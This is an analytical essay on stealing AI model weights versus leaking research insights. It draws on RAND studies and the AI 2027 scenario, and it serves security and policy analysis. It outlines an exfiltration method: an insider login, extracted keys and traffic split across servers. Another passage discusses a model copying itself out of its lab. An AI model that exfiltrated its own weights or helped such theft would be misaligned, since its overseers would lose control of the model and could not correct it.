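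In all three cases, the weights leaked from a copy that the developer had given to someone else. An AI-run lab could rule out this kind of leak by keeping every copy of its research model on its own servers.

Outsiders can sometimes use a model without having its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group got access to Mythos in April 2026 by guessing where it was located. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't do that once someone else has a copy of the weights.

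Nobody has publicly shown that a rival or a government has stolen a leading lab's newest weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because a careful thief would leave few signs. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, and might miss a break-in.

### How long the file takes to copy

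A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 100 megabits per second, 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- at one gigabit per second, 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A written description of a new training method might be about 700 words long, or four kilobytes. The slower connection could send it in less than a thousandth of a second. A person could read it aloud in five minutes, whereas reading out the weights at one number a second would take almost 32,000 years.

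Nobody can leak weights in conversation, but a terabyte of weights fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. To protect its weights, a lab has to stop people from copying them off the servers and limit how much data can leave the building.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) considers restricting the fast connections out of data centers the main challenge in protecting weights from insiders and organized criminals. If a lab capped all outgoing traffic from its research servers at one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to send one terabyte. Such a cap is realistic only for a model used only inside the lab, since servers that answer millions of customers must send far more data.

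The cap would barely slow a leak of written research. The Claude session that produced the 3SUM algorithm came to roughly 70 megabytes of text, which the same one-megabit connection could send in about ten minutes.

A patient thief can also steal the weights over a slow connection. Dean expected the weights of leading models to reach about 10 terabytes by April 2027. Sending 10 terabytes over two months takes about 15 megabits per second, which staff at a busy data center might not notice.

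Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. But his figures, 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion.

### How weights and insights differ in value

RAND's 2024 study describes weights as an AI developer's most valuable asset, because they result from all its spending on data, algorithms and computing. A thief gets the benefit of that spending without repeating it.

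In the later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare weights with insights. They write that weights give a thief an "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and adapt it without doing any research. The recipient of an insight gains nothing until it uses the insight to train or change its own model, but it can then reuse the insight in every later model. Suppose a rival had learned how to train models on people's preferences between answers before anyone published the technique. It would not have had a model to run that day, but it could have made every language model it trained afterward much more useful.

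Weights are easier to guard than insights because a lab can keep weights in a few known places. At the second of RAND's five security levels for weights, the lab keeps them on servers and off laptops. No lab could apply that rule to insights, because researchers have to write about and discuss them.

Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in passing. Anyone with the file can usually work out the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has and how large they are. If a lab's AI agents had invented a new architecture, a technician who had never heard of it would reveal it by leaking the weights.

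The file reveals much less about training. It doesn't contain the training data, the settings of the training run, or the experiments that failed. If a company's lead comes mainly from how it trains its models, a rival that steals one gets the finished model but little of the knowledge behind that lead.

### When the stolen model does the research

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that China would gain little by stealing GPT-4 without the recipe. But he expected this to change, and he most feared that a model able to do AI research by itself would be stolen just before an intelligence explosion. He thought even a country far behind could use the copy to automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish.

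Aschenbrenner compares stealing weights to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. For an AI-run lab, a better comparison is a duplicate of the scientists, who could explain why they chose one bomb shape over another and could design the next bomb.

This is a problem for Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that leaks nearly stop once people no longer hold the sensitive knowledge. A rival would have to recruit hundreds of people to get most of what the staff of a human-run lab know, but much of an AI-run lab's ability is in one file that could be taken in a single theft.

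A rival could try to recover the lab's methods by asking the stolen model about them, which might work if the lab had trained it on internal research records. The rival could also have thousands of copies of the model run experiments until they rediscovered the methods. If other material had leaked, such as a folder of logs or an overseer's half-understood summary, the rival could use the model to fill in the gaps. A model that had worked with the lab's internal tools could probably interpret the logs more easily than any other model.

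In each case, the recipient gets the understanding from the model, so the person who takes the model doesn't need to understand the research. That person could be someone who maintains the servers and has never read a research report.

A rival may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't query a model that a lab uses only internally, but the agents' logs are full of its answers. A billion tokens of logs would take up about 4 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit connection could send in five or six minutes. It is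 unclear how much research ability a rival could copy this way, though it would presumably be less than the weights provide.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed forecast of such a theft. In mid-2026, China's leading AI company, which the scenario calls DeepCent, is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. China's spies have long been stealing OpenBrain's ideas, but stealing the weights is a much larger operation that may work only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one.

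In the scenario "AI 2027", China waits until February 2027 to order the theft of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's administrator login to get into about 25 servers that run copies of the model. They extract the encryption keys, and each server then sends out about 4% of the file, or roughly 100 gigabytes. At just under a gigabyte per second, each piece takes a couple of minutes to send. The whole theft takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects something odd that morning, but too late to stop it.

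The scenario allows for an insider who is friendly, coerced or unwitting. An unwitting insider doesn't even know that a theft is happening. Klaus Fuchs, by contrast, understood the bomb well enough to describe it in detail.

By August 2027, DeepCent has the stolen model working and has trained it further. It is still progressing at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. Russia fails to get the weights, and the secrets its spies routinely steal are of little use because it has no major AI project of its own.

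Dean's supplement gives the assumptions behind the story. He expected about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to its most important secrets at the end of 2026, and about 20 of them to be working for China or being pressured by it. As AI took over the research, the company could limit access to 300 people in April 2027 and 100 by December, and the number of spies would fall to three and then to none. Dean assumes that staff with access can probably reproduce the secrets from memory. That seems reasonable for a lab where people do the research, but it may be wrong for the last 100 people with access at an AI-run lab.

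Some of these numbers draw on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's leading weights before 2030. The group was small, and its members already worried about the problem. A later scenario from the same organization, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also has China steal Agent-2, but it repeats the assumption without supporting it.

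A model could also copy itself out of a lab without human help. Dean gives OpenBrain's best model a 4% chance of doing this in August 2027 and a 30% chance in December, when it is far more capable. The 30% estimate is difficult to reconcile with Kokotajlo's claim that stopping AIs from leaking is not hard. Officials in the scenario worry that an escaped model might go to a rival, though it would not necessarily do so.

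### What the thief still needs

Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes about 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and many companies could afford that. Operating an AI-run lab takes far more. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% for experiments. A thief with a tenth as much computing, divided the same way, could still run 25,000 copies, which is a huge research staff, but could do only a tenth of the experiments. The thief couldn't learn which methods work at large scale without large training runs, so a shortage of chips would hold it back more than a shortage of copies.

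The thief also needs software to spread the model across many chips, and the tools and instructions that turn a language model into a research agent. Much of this is not in the weights file. Capable agents could write a lot of it, and the thief might already have software from its own models. Otherwise, the thief could benefit from documents like those Linwei Ding took from Google, which covered software for making thousands of chips work together.

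A bigger difficulty for the argument is that a model doesn't automatically know how its developers trained it. It learns this only if somebody includes the information in its training data or gives it the documents later. Labs often finish writing up a method only after using it to train a model, so the model is more likely to have learned about the methods behind its predecessor. This gap would be smaller for a model like the fictional Agent-2, which OpenBrain updates every day. But its answers could still be wrong, and a rival might have trouble telling which ones it had learned and which were plausible guesses.

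A stolen model may also be slow to rediscover the lab's methods. The agents that Epoch AI tested in 2026 could not match one recent human invention, even when they had probably read about it. If a rival had stolen those models, they would not have rebuilt a leading lab's methods by themselves. This limitation would matter less for models stolen from an AI-run lab, because agents there would already have invented most of the methods once.

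### How fast the copy goes out of date

A stolen model falls behind as the lab trains better ones. Better algorithms have made training roughly three times as efficient each year. If a lab's algorithms improve *m* times as fast, its methods *t* years after the theft are 3^(*mt*) times as efficient as those used to train the copy. The table compares ordinary progress with progress ten times as fast, the rate OpenBrain reaches in June 2027. In the last column, the thief uses the copy to do research and improves its own methods at half the lab's pace, as DeepCent does.

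| Time since the theft | Lab's advantage at ordinary speed | At ten times the speed | At ten times the speed, if the thief improves at half the lab's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 240 times | 16 times |

If research moves at its ordinary speed, a stolen copy's algorithms are still close to the lab's best after six months, with the lab ahead by a factor of 1.7. The lab would also be adding chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, and including that growth raises the lab's advantage to about 3.9 times. If research moves ten times faster, the copy is badly out of date within three months unless the thief uses it for research.

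The threefold rate may not hold, especially in a very fast period. The scenario predicts diminishing returns, with a guess that a burst of automated research might halve training costs only five to ten times before progress levels off. A 240-fold advantage is about eight halvings, so it may be near the ceiling. Late 2026 was much closer to the first column than the second, given that Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

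In the scenario, a theft can help a rival and still leave it further behind. DeepCent goes from six months behind OpenBrain in 2026 to two months behind in August 2027. But in late 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at about twice the ordinary speed, so six months is worth about a year of ordinary progress. In the summer of 2027, they are improving at 10 to 25 times the ordinary speed, so two months is worth 20 to 50 months.

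The copy can still be valuable, depending on what the thief would have had without it. If the lab moves at ordinary speed and a rival is six months behind, the stolen model is no better than what the rival would have built itself in six months. It may be worth even less if similar models are free to download, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. But if the lab has been moving ten times as fast for half a year, a rival working at ordinary speed would need five years to match its model's algorithms. So when a lab moves faster, a stolen model falls behind the lab's newest one sooner, but a rival working alone would take longer to match it.

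Some uses of a stolen model don't require the rival to keep up with newer ones. A model that can break into power companies' computers this year can probably still break into many of them next year. Similarly, old centrifuges were good enough for a country that wanted only a few nuclear bombs.

A rival that wants to keep up with the lab will need more than one theft. If the lab notices the first and locks down its servers, the rival has to update its copy with newer ideas, which it may have to get from people or logs. In the scenario, China still has one spy at OpenBrain after the theft, who passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Wiretaps expose the spy in August 2027, and DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. Such a spy would need to know which new ideas worked and roughly what they were, but the stolen model might be able to work out the rest.
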